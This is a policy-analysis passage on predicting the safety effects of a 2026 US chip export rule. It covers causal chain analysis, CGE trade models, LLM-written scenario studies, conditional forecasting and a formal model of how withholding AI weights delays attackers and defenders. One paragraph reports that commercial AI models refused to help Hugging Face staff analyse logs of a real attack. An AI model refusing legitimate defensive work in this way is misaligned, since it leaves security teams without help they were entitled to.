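A government has to decide on an export control before it can see how developers and other states will respond. The European Union has faced the same problem with trade agreements, and since 1999 it has commissioned sustainability impact assessments, which predict an agreement's effects on incomes, society and the environment during negotiations. These assessments use causal chain analysis to trace the social and environmental effects of a change in trade, and economic models to estimate how much trade and production will change.

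### The method from Manchester

In July 1999 the European Commission hired researchers from the universities of Manchester and Nottingham to assess a round of WTO talks that ministers hoped to launch in Seattle that winter. The researchers had about two months to design a method and another two to apply it. *WTO New Round Sustainability Impact Assessment Study* (Kirkpatrick, Lee and Morrissey, 1999) explained that analysts had well-established ways to assess a single project, such as a dam, but no accepted way to combine the economic, social and environmental effects of an international agreement. The researchers adapted the stages of environmental impact assessment to trade.

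A timber tariff illustrates the stages. Stipanovich (2022), in *Environmental Assessment of Trade*, describes the Awá, an Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon whose forest illegal loggers are cutting down, partly because trade has increased demand for wood. Suppose the EU is considering cutting its tariff on Brazilian timber.

1. Screening removes the parts of the agreement that are unlikely to have significant effects. A simpler customs form would probably go, and the timber tariff would stay.
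2. Scoping sets the terms of the study: which timber products to cover, which methods to use and whom to consult.
3. The analyst describes a baseline, meaning what would happen without the agreement, and one or more scenarios, such as halving the tariff or abolishing it. The forest is already shrinking, so the baseline is the forest that would otherwise remain in, say, 2035.
4. Next comes the causal chain itself. A lower tariff makes Brazilian timber cheaper in Europe, European buyers order more, loggers cut more trees, and the Awá lose land while sawmill workers earn more. The analyst also looks for feedback, for example if scarcer trees push the price of timber back up.
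5. The analyst rates how significant each effect is.
6. Consultation with officials, experts and campaign groups runs alongside the other work.
7. Finally, the analyst proposes "flanking measures", which are policies to reduce the harm or increase the benefits. Paying for forest patrols would be one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose nine core indicators for the effects. Three were economic (average real income, investment and employment), three social (equity and poverty; health and education; and gender inequality) and three environmental (the quality of air, water and land; biodiversity; and other natural resources).

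The significance rating depends on how much stress the affected area is already under, which way conditions were heading anyway, how large, widespread and lasting the change is, and whether local institutions can limit the damage. Losing 1,000 hectares of forest would therefore be rated as more significant where little forest remains and the police can't stop illegal logging. The rating is a structured judgement, so two careful analysts could disagree about it.

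The researchers acknowledged that they had little evidence for the chain. They thought many of its links were too poorly described to assess, with a partial exception for the steps from trade policy to trade and from trade to the economy.

### What economic models solve for

For those better-understood steps, analysts often use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a set of equations that describes whole economies, usually those of many countries. In the model, households buy what they most want within their incomes, and firms produce as cheaply as they can. A computer then finds the prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market.

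The modeller first adjusts the equations until their solution matches the real economy in a recent year. The modeller then applies a "shock", which is a change to something the model takes as given, such as a tariff rate, and solves the equations again. The difference between the two solutions is the predicted effect, given as percentage changes in output, prices, employment, imports and exports for each sector in each country, along with totals such as national income.

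A CGE model can capture effects that a study of a single market would miss. If a ban shrinks America's chip industry, its engineers look for other jobs, wages in neighbouring industries fall a little, and those industries grow. But the standard version compares two equilibria without modelling the path between them, so it can't predict a rush to buy before a deadline, as apparently happened before the Dutch and Japanese controls.

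### Turning a licence into a number

A modeller can enter a tariff directly into an economic model because it is already a price, but has to convert a licence requirement into a price or a quantity first.

For the price, many models assume that buyers divide their orders between American and other suppliers according to a formula like this:

US sales ÷ other sales = *k* × (US price ÷ other price)^−σ

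Here *k* is a constant and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. If a control acts like a tax at rate *t*, the US price rises by a factor of 1 + *t*, and the ratio of US to other sales falls to (1 + *t*)^−σ of its old value. Working backwards gives the control's export-tax equivalent, if other prices stay the same:

| Fall in the ratio of US to other sales | Equivalent tax if σ = 5 | Equivalent tax if σ = 3 |
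|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 71% |
| 99% | 151% | 364% |
| 100% | None exists | None exists |

No finite tax brings sales to zero in this formula, so anyone modelling a ban, as in the last row, has to pick a very large tax or remove the trade by hand. The other rows, like the earlier tax estimates, depend heavily on the elasticity.

The alternative is to fix a quantity and use the model to calculate the price. Some controls specify a quantity. For example, BIS's January 2026 policy on H200-class chips limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what customers receive for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A modeller could enter that limit as a ceiling, but it would have been a poor forecast of actual sales, since China reportedly blocked the imports.

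The November 2026 rule doesn't specify how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. Its limit of 12 million TPP determines when a data centre needs a licence, and BIS will then review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The loss depends on how many applications BIS refuses and how many operators never apply. The modeller has to guess both, so the most important number in the forecast is an assumption.

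The breadth of the sectors is another obstacle. Many CGE models use the Global Trade Analysis Project's database, which divides each economy into 65 sectors and puts AI chips in the same sector as televisions. A model built on it could predict a fall in Malaysia's electronics imports, but could not show that one tenant of a data centre lost access while another kept it.

### What models of chip restrictions have predicted

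One of the best-known forecasts is Boston Consulting Group's 2020 report *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, which simulated companies' market shares rather than using a CGE model. It predicted that if the restrictions of the time stayed in place, American chip firms would lose 16% of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share over three to five years. If the US banned all chip sales to Chinese customers, they would lose 37% of their revenue and 18 points. With less revenue, the firms would do less research and later become less competitive.

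The 37% is close to what a simple calculation gives. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law-review article, cites figures showing that China buys 31.4% of the world's chips and that American firms supply 53.4% of those. American sales to China are therefore about 17% of the world market. Since American firms had 50.2% of that market in 2023, a total ban would directly cost them about a third of their sales.

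The forecast for the milder case looks less accurate. American firms had slightly less than half of the market when Boston Consulting Group wrote, and their share was no lower in 2023, even though the US had tightened its restrictions in between. That doesn't refute the model, because demand for AI chips grew in a way few people expected in 2020, and the American share might have been higher still without the controls. But a government relying on the forecast would have expected a visible decline.

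*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022), a WTO working paper by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, uses a general equilibrium model in which firms learn from the foreign goods they buy to simulate the world splitting into two rival blocs. Projected welfare losses, roughly meaning lost purchasing power, reached up to 12% in some regions and were largest in poorer ones. The losses were much smaller when the model left out this learning.

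The modelled split is far broader than any chip control, so the 12% can't be used to estimate the effect of the November rule. The comparison is more useful because it shows that an assumption about how ideas spread can matter more than the size of the trade barrier. "Technology" in such a model means productivity, so an AI system that finds software flaws twice as fast would count as a gain whether a security team or a criminal used it.

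### How the predictions have turned out

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let economists compare CGE forecasts with results. In 2005 the economist Timothy Kehoe evaluated three prominent models of the agreement and found that they had drastically underestimated its effect on trade within North America and had failed to predict much of the difference between sectors. Other changes, such as the collapse of the Mexican peso in the agreement's first year, may explain some of the errors. But a model that gets the sectors wrong is an unreliable basis for the later steps, since the environmental and social effects depend on which sectors grow.

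Nobody appears to have checked causal chain analysis for AI-related measures in a comparable way. Doing so would be harder, because a prediction such as "deforestation will be significant" is difficult to mark as right or wrong.

### Criticisms of the assessments, and replies

Critics have objected most to the timing. The EU and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that includes Brazil, announced an agreement in June 2019, before the consultants had finished the sustainability assessment. The Veblen Institute, a French think tank, and four other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who concluded in 2021 that the Commission should have completed the assessment before the negotiations ended. Stipanovich, who studied the same talks, also writes that the negotiations moved faster than the assessment, and that the assessment relied on disputed knowledge.

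A late assessment may still be useful, because drafts can reach negotiators before the final report. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on a draft, and they lose the chance to correct it while corrections could still affect the negotiations.

Stipanovich also found that environmental assessments of trade in the US and the EU had at times become box-ticking exercises. She warns that governments may use them to market agreements they have already decided to sign. A government that pays for the study of its own policy has an interest in finding mild effects. She would repair the assessments rather than drop them, because she thinks most of their faults are fixable in principle and that they can still bring the public into decisions about trade.

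The OECD's *Sustainability impact assessments of free trade agreements*, a critical review by Evdokia Moïsé and Stela Rubínová, similarly concludes that economic modelling, causal chain analysis and consultation each have strengths and limitations that policymakers need to understand to draw reliable conclusions. It also describes the assessments as a useful opportunity for dialogue that can rebuild confidence in trade policy.

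This defence works better for trade agreements than for export controls. Negotiators spend years on an agreement and its existence is public, so assessors have time to consult. Officials usually prepare a control in private, because an early announcement would let buyers stockpile. An assessor with access to the draft could still do the analysis in secret, but couldn't ask data centres or hospitals how they would respond.

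### The three-part test in American law

Congress wrote a short exercise in prediction into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act requires a process, led by the President, for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the officials involved must take three things into account:

- the development of these technologies in foreign countries
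- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States
- how effective the controls would be at limiting their spread to foreign countries

In causal chain analysis, foreign development is part of the baseline, limiting the technology's spread is the direct effect, and the effect on American development is indirect. All three concern who will have the technology, so officials can satisfy the test without considering what people do with it or whether anyone is safer.

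Cremean applied the test to AI chips. On foreign development, she found that the US and its allies controlled most of the industry, while China had about 7% of chip sales but was spending heavily to catch up. On the effect at home, she weighed the time that controls allow for building American factories against the sales that chip firms lose. On effectiveness, she cited the surge in Dutch and Japanese equipment sales to argue that controls do little unless allies adopt them too. She concluded that controls on AI hardware might bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall.

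In weighing the domestic effect, she wrongly attributes the $130 billion fall in American suppliers' market value to the October 2022 chip controls. Crosignani and colleagues measured that fall around a different policy, the blacklisting of individual Chinese customers.

She also treats the test as governing AI export controls in general. The statute's wording is narrower, because the test is part of the process for identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies, a term Congress didn't define, and refers to controls imposed under that section. BIS can also impose controls under other powers. The statute requires officials to "take into account" three points but sets no standard that a control has to meet, so they could find that a control would probably fail and adopt it anyway.

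The same section requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress on the results of these controls at least every 180 days. It also requires the State Department to propose that the relevant international groups control the same technologies. If a group hasn't agreed within three years, the agency concerned may decide whether national security still justifies unilateral controls on the technology.

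### What BIS has to publish

Before most federal rules take effect, the agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. A section of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from these requirements and from the usual judicial review. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and explain the amendment's intent and rationale. The section doesn't require anyone to publish that explanation or to estimate the amendment's effects.

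Emerging and foundational technologies are a partial exception, because the process for identifying them must include a period for public comment. The 2018 act also declares a general policy of using export controls only after "full consideration" of their impact on the American economy. Cremean takes this to mean that an economic impact assessment should come before controls on AI. But the declaration covers economic impact rather than safety, and it does not require BIS to publish what it considered.

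Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, tells agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules, including rules on exports of non-military goods. An analysis under that order could cover safety, but the order creates no right enforceable in court.

The public can comment on the November 2026 rule only now that it has taken effect. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the effective date. BIS itself may not have weighed the rule's likely effects. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

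### The November 2026 rule as a causal chain

No published assessment appears to have used causal chain analysis to trace the effects of this rule, or any other export control, through to AI safety. The method's stages do apply, though, and working through them shows which estimates are missing.

At the screening stage, an analyst could set aside the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, since BIS never enforced that rule. The analyst would keep the licence requirements for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for chips going to the five listed countries, along with a less noticed provision on chip design. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer has approved or authorised status. Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't already approved. This provision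 affects who can supply chips rather than who can rent them, so it needs a separate causal chain. The table below covers only the data-centre requirement.

The baseline is hard to settle. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already required licences, but the status of remote access was in dispute. If BIS is right that a 2023 control already covered some remote access, the new rule partly restates old law, and some of the predicted effect comes from the earlier measure. Nearly all of the effect comes from the new rule if companies were previously free to rent access to the chips.

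If BIS refused licences for half of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, China would lose 12% of its AI computing power, based on the Institute for Progress estimate. If BIS refused licences for all of it, China would lose 24%. The lag formula and assumptions from the discussion of scarce chips then give the delay in each scenario.

| Step | Predicted change | Evidence available |
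|---|---|---|
| Measure | Data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | The text of the rule; no record yet of how strictly BIS applies it |
| Supply: chips shipped | Fewer advanced chips go to data centres with Chinese customers | Monthly trade records, which mix AI chips with other goods |
| **A trade analyst's data stop here** | | |
| Supply: computing power rented | China loses 12% or 24% | One think tank's estimate; contracts are private |
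| Models built and released | A delay of about half a month, or a little over a month; effect on safeguards and open weights unknown | A formula and a few release dates |
| Use in sectors | Some users wait, others switch to a different model | Download counts and partial traffic data |
| Safety outcome | More harm or less | Incident reports, which don't record why someone chose a model |

The trade data end halfway through the supply step, earlier than in the timber case, because customs records don't show who rents a chip after delivery.

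Public records may improve. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would improve the count of chips but wouldn't show who rents them. Public analysts couldn't get that information from the monthly reports that the rule requires for US-headquartered recipients in the five countries either, because those reports go to BIS.

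The method fits worst when it comes to rating significance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues sorted effects into greater, lesser and no significance. The loss of computing power would be of greater significance for Moonshot, which rents its chips, and lesser for Alibaba, which owns many. But the effect on harm could be large in either direction, and none of the three ratings describes that. They had separate procedures for dealing with uncertainty, which would help an assessor, but the accurate entry in the last row would be "possibly significant, direction unknown".

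Consultation could fill some of the gaps. Chip makers and cloud companies have the most money at stake and will probably send most of the comments on the rule. To learn about safety, BIS would also need to hear from those further along the causal chain, such as hospitals that run Chinese models, security teams, and developers who could say whether a chip shortage would lead them to cut testing.

Flanking measures may be the most useful part of the method here, because some make sense whether or not the rule as a whole makes anyone safer, so officials could try them without settling that question first. BIS could license a data centre on condition that its Chinese customer publishes safety tests before releasing a model, much as its January policy attached conditions to sales of the H200. It could also exempt computing power used only for safety testing, as it already does for commercial recommender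 systems. Either step could backfire if developers passed off ordinary training as testing, so BIS would have to inspect how the chips were used, which would be difficult.

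## Predicting effects with written scenarios, forecasts and formal models

Causal chain analysis can list the steps between the November 2026 rule and a breach at a hospital, but nobody has numbers for most of those steps. To fill the gaps, some researchers ask people to rate stories a language model has written about a policy. Others pool the estimates of many forecasters, or calculate who gets a dangerous capability and when.

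### Stories with and without the policy

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems.

1. They took 50 harms that generative AI might do through the news media from an earlier study.
2. GPT-4 wrote three short stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029.
3. GPT-4 then read Article 50 and rewrote each story as if it were in force.
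4. Two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 harms, which left 117 pairs of stories.
5. The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States to rate the stories. Six people read each pair and scored both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and how far the harm fell on vulnerable groups.

Average severity fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the average score for the number of people affected fell by 0.23. Of the ten broad themes of harm, legal rights improved most, with severity falling by 0.89. Every story in that theme was about copyright. Hacking and other security harms showed no significant change.

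These ratings depend heavily on what GPT-4 assumed. In one story, a made-up scandal forces a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article has an "AI-generated" label, and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. A legislator would want to know whether real readers notice such labels, but GPT-4 wrote that they did, so the raters were judging a story in which the law had already worked.

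GPT-4 also described a narrow range of harms. When the researchers asked for harms to well-being in general, it wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm. They got a wider range only by naming each harm themselves. An analyst studying an export control would probably also have to name the indirect effects, which are the ones the analyst most needs help finding.

### Searching two billion combinations

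Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used the same idea to compare whole packages of policies for addressing political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested the policies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. They suggested 31 for political manipulation. A package can include or omit each one, so there are just over two billion (2³¹) possible packages.

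Each package gets a score:

*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

- *M* is the reduction in harm. A language model rewrites three stories as if the package were in force, and *M* is the average of 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in the number of people affected.
- *C* is the cost. Experts rate each remedy from 1 to 3, and the ratings are added up. Here the researchers themselves served as the experts. A remedy that any of them considered illegal or unworkable gets a 4, which rules it out.
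- *D* is public support. It is the average, over the remedies in the package, of people's agreement (1 to 7) multiplied by the priority they give it (1 to 3).

The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are for policymakers to choose. Because the three terms use different scales, the researchers first converted each to standard deviations from its average. In an invented example, a package scores 1 on harm reduction, 0.5 on cost and 0.8 on support. With equal weights, *F* is (1 − 0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.43. If cost gets half the weight and the other two terms get a quarter each, *F* falls to 0.2.

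Paying people to rate so many stories would have cost too much, so OpenAI's o3-mini rated them, using instructions that the researchers had refined until its ratings resembled people's. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, chose which packages to try. For political manipulation, it started by scoring about 200 random packages. It then combined pairs, favouring those with high scores, made a few random changes, and repeated this until the scores stopped improving. A run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

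With equal weights, the search usually chose one or two cheap, popular remedies. When only harm reduction counted, it chose 11 on average, often including some that the experts had called unworkable. Repeated runs tended to produce different packages with similar scores, so the output is best used as a shortlist, as Barnett and colleagues intend.

The researchers say their data reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation". In tests, o3-mini's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The method can therefore predict a crowd's average opinion of a story fairly well. But individual raters hardly agreed with one another in the larger set of ratings used to develop the model's instructions (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Neither study compares people's opinions with what happened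 after a law took effect.

### Adapting the stories to an export control

The media remedies mostly tell someone close to the harm to behave differently, such as a publisher or a social media company. An export control applies to a seller of chips, and any effect on a hospital passes through prices, rival products and purchasing decisions. The method would need several changes:

- The stories would have to start from outside estimates of supply, such as a loss of 12% or 24% of China's AI computing power. Otherwise the language model would make up its own figures.
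- Each estimate would need a separate story for every plausible response. The developer might switch to Huawei chips, a rival might fill the gap, or the hospital's supplier might wait. Someone would then have to estimate how likely each response is, because a story about one hospital doesn't show how many others are like it.
- Hospital IT managers would be better judges than the public of whether a supplier would really switch models. The public could still rate how bad a leak of patient records would be.
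- The raters should include people outside the United States, since many of the affected patients are in China.
- The instructions would have to allow for a policy that makes things worse. *M* can be negative, but the remedies in the 2026 study were all meant to reduce harm.

With these changes, the method could help officials decide whom to consult and what to ask, but it still couldn't estimate the size of the effect.

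### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

In judgmental forecasting, many people estimate the probability of an event that someone can check later. To study a policy, a forecasting platform can ask two conditional questions about the same outcome, one assuming the government adopts the rule and one assuming it doesn't. After the decision, the platform cancels the question whose condition wasn't met and scores the answers to the other once the outcome is known.

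The two probabilities can differ greatly even if the rule does nothing, so the difference between them can be mistaken for the rule's effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI-run cyberattack this year. The government adopts a chip rule 90% of the time after such an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance of a major hospital breach next year is 50% after an attack and 10% otherwise, with or without the rule. A perfectly informed forecaster would put the chance of a breach at 38% if the government adopts the rule and 11% if it doesn't. These forecasts differ because the rule's adoption is a sign that an attack has probably happened.

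Regulators also issue real chip rules in response to events. Morrison Foerster describes worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight at the time BIS issued the November 2026 rule. Someone who heard about the rule in advance could reasonably have concluded that smuggling was worse than they had thought.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by including the common cause in the condition. In the example, if both questions specify that an attack has happened, both answers are 50% and the false effect disappears. Asking just before the decision also helps, because forecasters then know most of what officials know. A platform could instead ask for the effect itself, but nobody could score the answers, because only one of the two futures happens. Deciding some borderline licence applications by lot would solve the problem, but a national security agency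 seems very unlikely to agree to it.

### What forecasters have predicted about chip controls

Several forecasting questions about AI exports have resolved. One way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

- will_aldred (2024), in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether this would happen before 2025. The 48 forecasters gave it 1%, and it didn't happen. The Brier score is 0.0001.
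- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* asked about broad new controls on chips, cloud access or model weights taking effect between May and December 2025. The final forecast was 5%, and none did. The Brier score is 0.0025.
- Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024) asked about orders of AI chips from the US or its allies before 2027. The 29 forecasters gave it 50%, and it happened. The Brier score is 0.25.

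The RAND result looks excellent partly because 5% was the last forecast before the question closed, when there was little time left for a new rule. A fair test would use forecasts from months earlier. The question about chip orders has a score that includes earlier forecasts, because Metaculus's baseline score covers the whole time a question is open. The forecasters' combined prediction scored −11.3, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score zero.

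Forecasters can take into account how others respond to export rules. About 1,800 people answered Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, which asked about exports to China before 14 March 2026 and resolved as no. One of the listed reasons to expect a no was that China itself had blocked the H200.

Other questions depend heavily on their wording and on the records available to resolve them. In Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, 74 forecasters put the chance of such controls before 2026 at 75%. The AI Diffusion Rule added a control on model weights in January 2025, but forecasters had to guess whether weights count as software and whether an unenforced rule counts. Lawrence (2023), another Metaculus user, asked whether controlled chips would be exported to China by certain dates. Metaculus annulled the question in March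 2025, so nobody got a score. Smuggling is hard to forecast for money or points because smugglers try to hide the evidence needed to resolve the question.

All these questions are about rules or supply, not harm, and none is conditional on a chip rule. Metaculus forecasters gave a 71% chance that, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. That forecast is conditional, but on a technical achievement rather than a policy.

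The RAND Forecasting Initiative came closer to studying a control's effects when it asked whether China would produce two types of advanced lithography machine that US rules restrict, one by January 2026 and a more advanced one by January 2030. The project began with the effects of the controls, but its questions covered only what China would achieve with them in place. Without matching forecasts for a world without controls, the answers can't show what the controls changed.

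RAND later compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. Only the 2026 deadline had passed by then, so this is weak evidence about which method is better.

Researchers can ask expert panels about causes directly. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago, asked economists whether chip controls would "contribute substantially" to American dominance of the industry over ten years, and whether they would substantially raise China's presence in it. Market shares after ten years won't show who was right, because nobody will know what the shares would have been without the controls.

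Safety outcomes may also be years away, and forecasters do better with near-term events. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes an early solution. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, broke three scenarios for AI and US–China relations into measurable indicators, such as the volume of trade between the two countries, and had about 1,000 people forecast them. Researchers could do the same with the steps between a chip rule and a breach, but accurate forecasts of each step wouldn't prove that one step causes the next.

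### A model of who gets delayed

Race models describe developers while they are still building AI systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts after a laboratory has built an AI model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the weights, other people look for a substitute. They might steal one, distil one or wait for a foreign developer to publish one.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can pursue substitutes even when access is restricted. Defenders include software maintainers and security teams, many of them with few resources. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The main variables are:

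- *λ*_S and *λ*_D, the rates at which adversaries and defenders find an adequate substitute. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*).
- *q*_S and *q*_D, the capability each group gains.
- *n*, how widely defenders take part, and *η*, how much protection wider participation adds.
- *m*, the continuing harm from opportunistic attackers.
- *b*, the other benefits of access, such as privacy and competition.
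- *I*, the one-time cost of a release that nobody can recall.
- *ρ*, the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years.

Social welfare is the discounted sum of *b* minus harm, less *I*. Harm grows with adversaries' capability, shrinks with defenders' capability, and includes *m*. Commey uses this formula to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards.

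Chip controls enter the formal model through its two rates. Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft and foreign releases. A chip control slows the training of future foreign models but, as Commey notes, can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

Slower foreign model releases also affect defenders. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models from commercial providers, but their requests were refused because the material contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. If chip controls had delayed GLM-5.2 past July, the analysis would have taken longer.

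Commey's illustrative starting values are 0.95 for *λ*_S and 0.70 for *λ*_D. Suppose, using invented figures, that foreign releases account for 0.20 of the adversaries' rate and 0.50 of the defenders', and that a chip control halves both amounts. The adversaries' amount is smaller because they can also steal models.

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without the control | 0.95 | 0.70 |
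| Rate with the control | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Average wait without it | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Average wait with it | 14.1 months | 26.7 months |
| Chance of a substitute within a year | Falls from 61% to 57% | Falls from 50% to 36% |

The control delays adversaries by a month and a half and defenders by more than nine months. If foreign releases instead accounted for 0.50 of the adversaries' rate and 0.20 of the defenders', the delays would be about four and a half months for adversaries and three for defenders. Which group is delayed more depends on how much each relies on published foreign models.

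The simplest version of the model converts delays into harm using each group's expected discounted time with access, *λ* ÷ [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)]. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the control in the table cuts this time from 2.09 to 2.02 years for adversaries and from 1.90 to 1.61 years for defenders. Multiplying by the baseline capability gains, 1.10 for adversaries and about 1.05 for defenders, gives losses of 0.07 for adversaries and 0.31 for defenders. The control therefore reduces harm only if a unit of adversary capability does more than about 4.4 times as much damage as a unit of defender capability prevents.

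This calculation probably understates the benefit of the control. In the formal model, harm from opportunistic attackers depends only on what the laboratory itself releases. But a foreign open-weight model would help these attackers too, so delaying it would also prevent some of that harm.

The model also shows how chip controls and decisions to withhold weights can reinforce each other. Selected defenders get a head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time *τ*. If *μ* is the rate at which they deploy it, the probability is:

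*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*_S) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*_S)*τ*))

With Commey's value of 2.5 for *μ* and a one-year window, the chip control in the table raises this from 70% to 72%. The gain is small because the defenders were already quick and the control barely slowed the adversaries.

The model is more useful for showing what would need to be measured than for predicting effects, and none of these results is evidence that it can predict them. Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. Controlled access was the best policy in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32.3% with wider ones.

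### One question for all three

Take the question of whether the November 2026 rule will lead to more or fewer hospital breaches by the end of 2028.

| Method | What it could answer | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario simulation | Which routes from the rule to a breach seem plausible, and how bad each would be | How often each one happens |
| Conditional forecasting | How likely a given number of reported breaches is if BIS refuses most licences, and if it grants most | Whether the licensing decisions cause the difference; unreported breaches |
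| Commey's model | Whether attackers or defenders lose more, once someone supplies the rates | The rates themselves, chip prices and retaliation by China |

A forecasting platform can no longer score forecasts for a world without the rule, because BIS has already adopted it. The platform can still ask questions that depend on how BIS applies the rule, such as whether Moonshot will publish a major new model in 2027 if BIS raises the limit of 12 million TPP that year. The forecasts might not isolate the effect of a higher limit, because BIS might raise it in response to Chinese developers finding other chips, which would also help Moonshot.

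Questions about licences and rentals may be hard to settle. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Those records could show who was renting what, but they stay in company files.

Commey's model is hard to apply to this rule for a different reason. It assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and that nothing disrupts all the groups at once. The rule simultaneously restricted every Chinese company that rents large amounts of computing power abroad, so if one developer is delayed, the others are more likely to be delayed too.

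Forecasts could supply some of the model's missing rates. If forecasters estimate a 40% chance that small hospitals' security teams will have an adequate model within a year, *λ*_D is −ln(1 − 0.4), or about 0.51. Researchers could later check that forecast by surveying hospitals. A forecast for adversaries would be much harder to check, because a state agency that steals a model is unlikely to announce it.

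## Why predictions lose accuracy when indirect effects dominate

Even if an analyst had fairly good estimates of every quantity that the scenarios, forecasts and formulas leave open, the prediction could still be wrong about whether hospital breaches will rise or fall. An indirect effect usually takes more steps than the direct one and often pushes in the opposite direction. It also depends on people who may change their behaviour once they know about the rule.

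### Long chains

The path from the chip controls to a patient in a Chinese hospital has five links. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts the direction of each link 80% of the time (an invented figure). The chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

The final answer can still be right by luck, because two mistakes cancel out. Suppose a chip shortage really leads to more open-weight models, and these lead to more breaches. An analyst who gets both links backwards will think that a shortage means fewer open-weight models and that fewer such models mean more breaches. The conclusion, more breaches, is correct. If each mistake reverses the result and the mistakes are independent, any even number of them leaves the final direction right. The probability of this is:

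P = (1 + (2*p* − 1)^*k*) ÷ 2

Here *p* is the chance of being right about one link and *k* is the number of links. With five links and an 80% chance of being right about each, P is (1 + 0.6⁵) ÷ 2, or 54%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

| Links, each with an 80% chance of being right | All links right | Final direction right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
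| 4 | 41% | 56% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |

The analyst would need to be right about each link 95% of the time to have an 80% chance of getting the final direction right over five links.

Real mistakes are seldom independent, since someone who overrates the importance of chips will probably do so at several links. A mistake can also break the chain instead of reversing it, if a link turns out to have no effect. But the formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence improves a prediction. In the case of DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals, there is good evidence for two of the five links. If the analyst treats those two as certain and is right 80% of the time about each of the other three, the chance of predicting the right direction rises from 54% to 61%.

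Errors in the estimated size of an effect also grow. Suppose each of the five estimates has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. Their product then has the same chance of being within a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If the prediction is 100 breaches, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true number is below about 21 or above about 470.

### Opposing paths

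A second problem arises when the analyst adds up the paths. In another invented example, the analyst estimates that a rule prevents 10 leaks of patient records a year by slowing one developer, but causes 8 others because some hospitals switch to a model that is easier to manipulate. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 4, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

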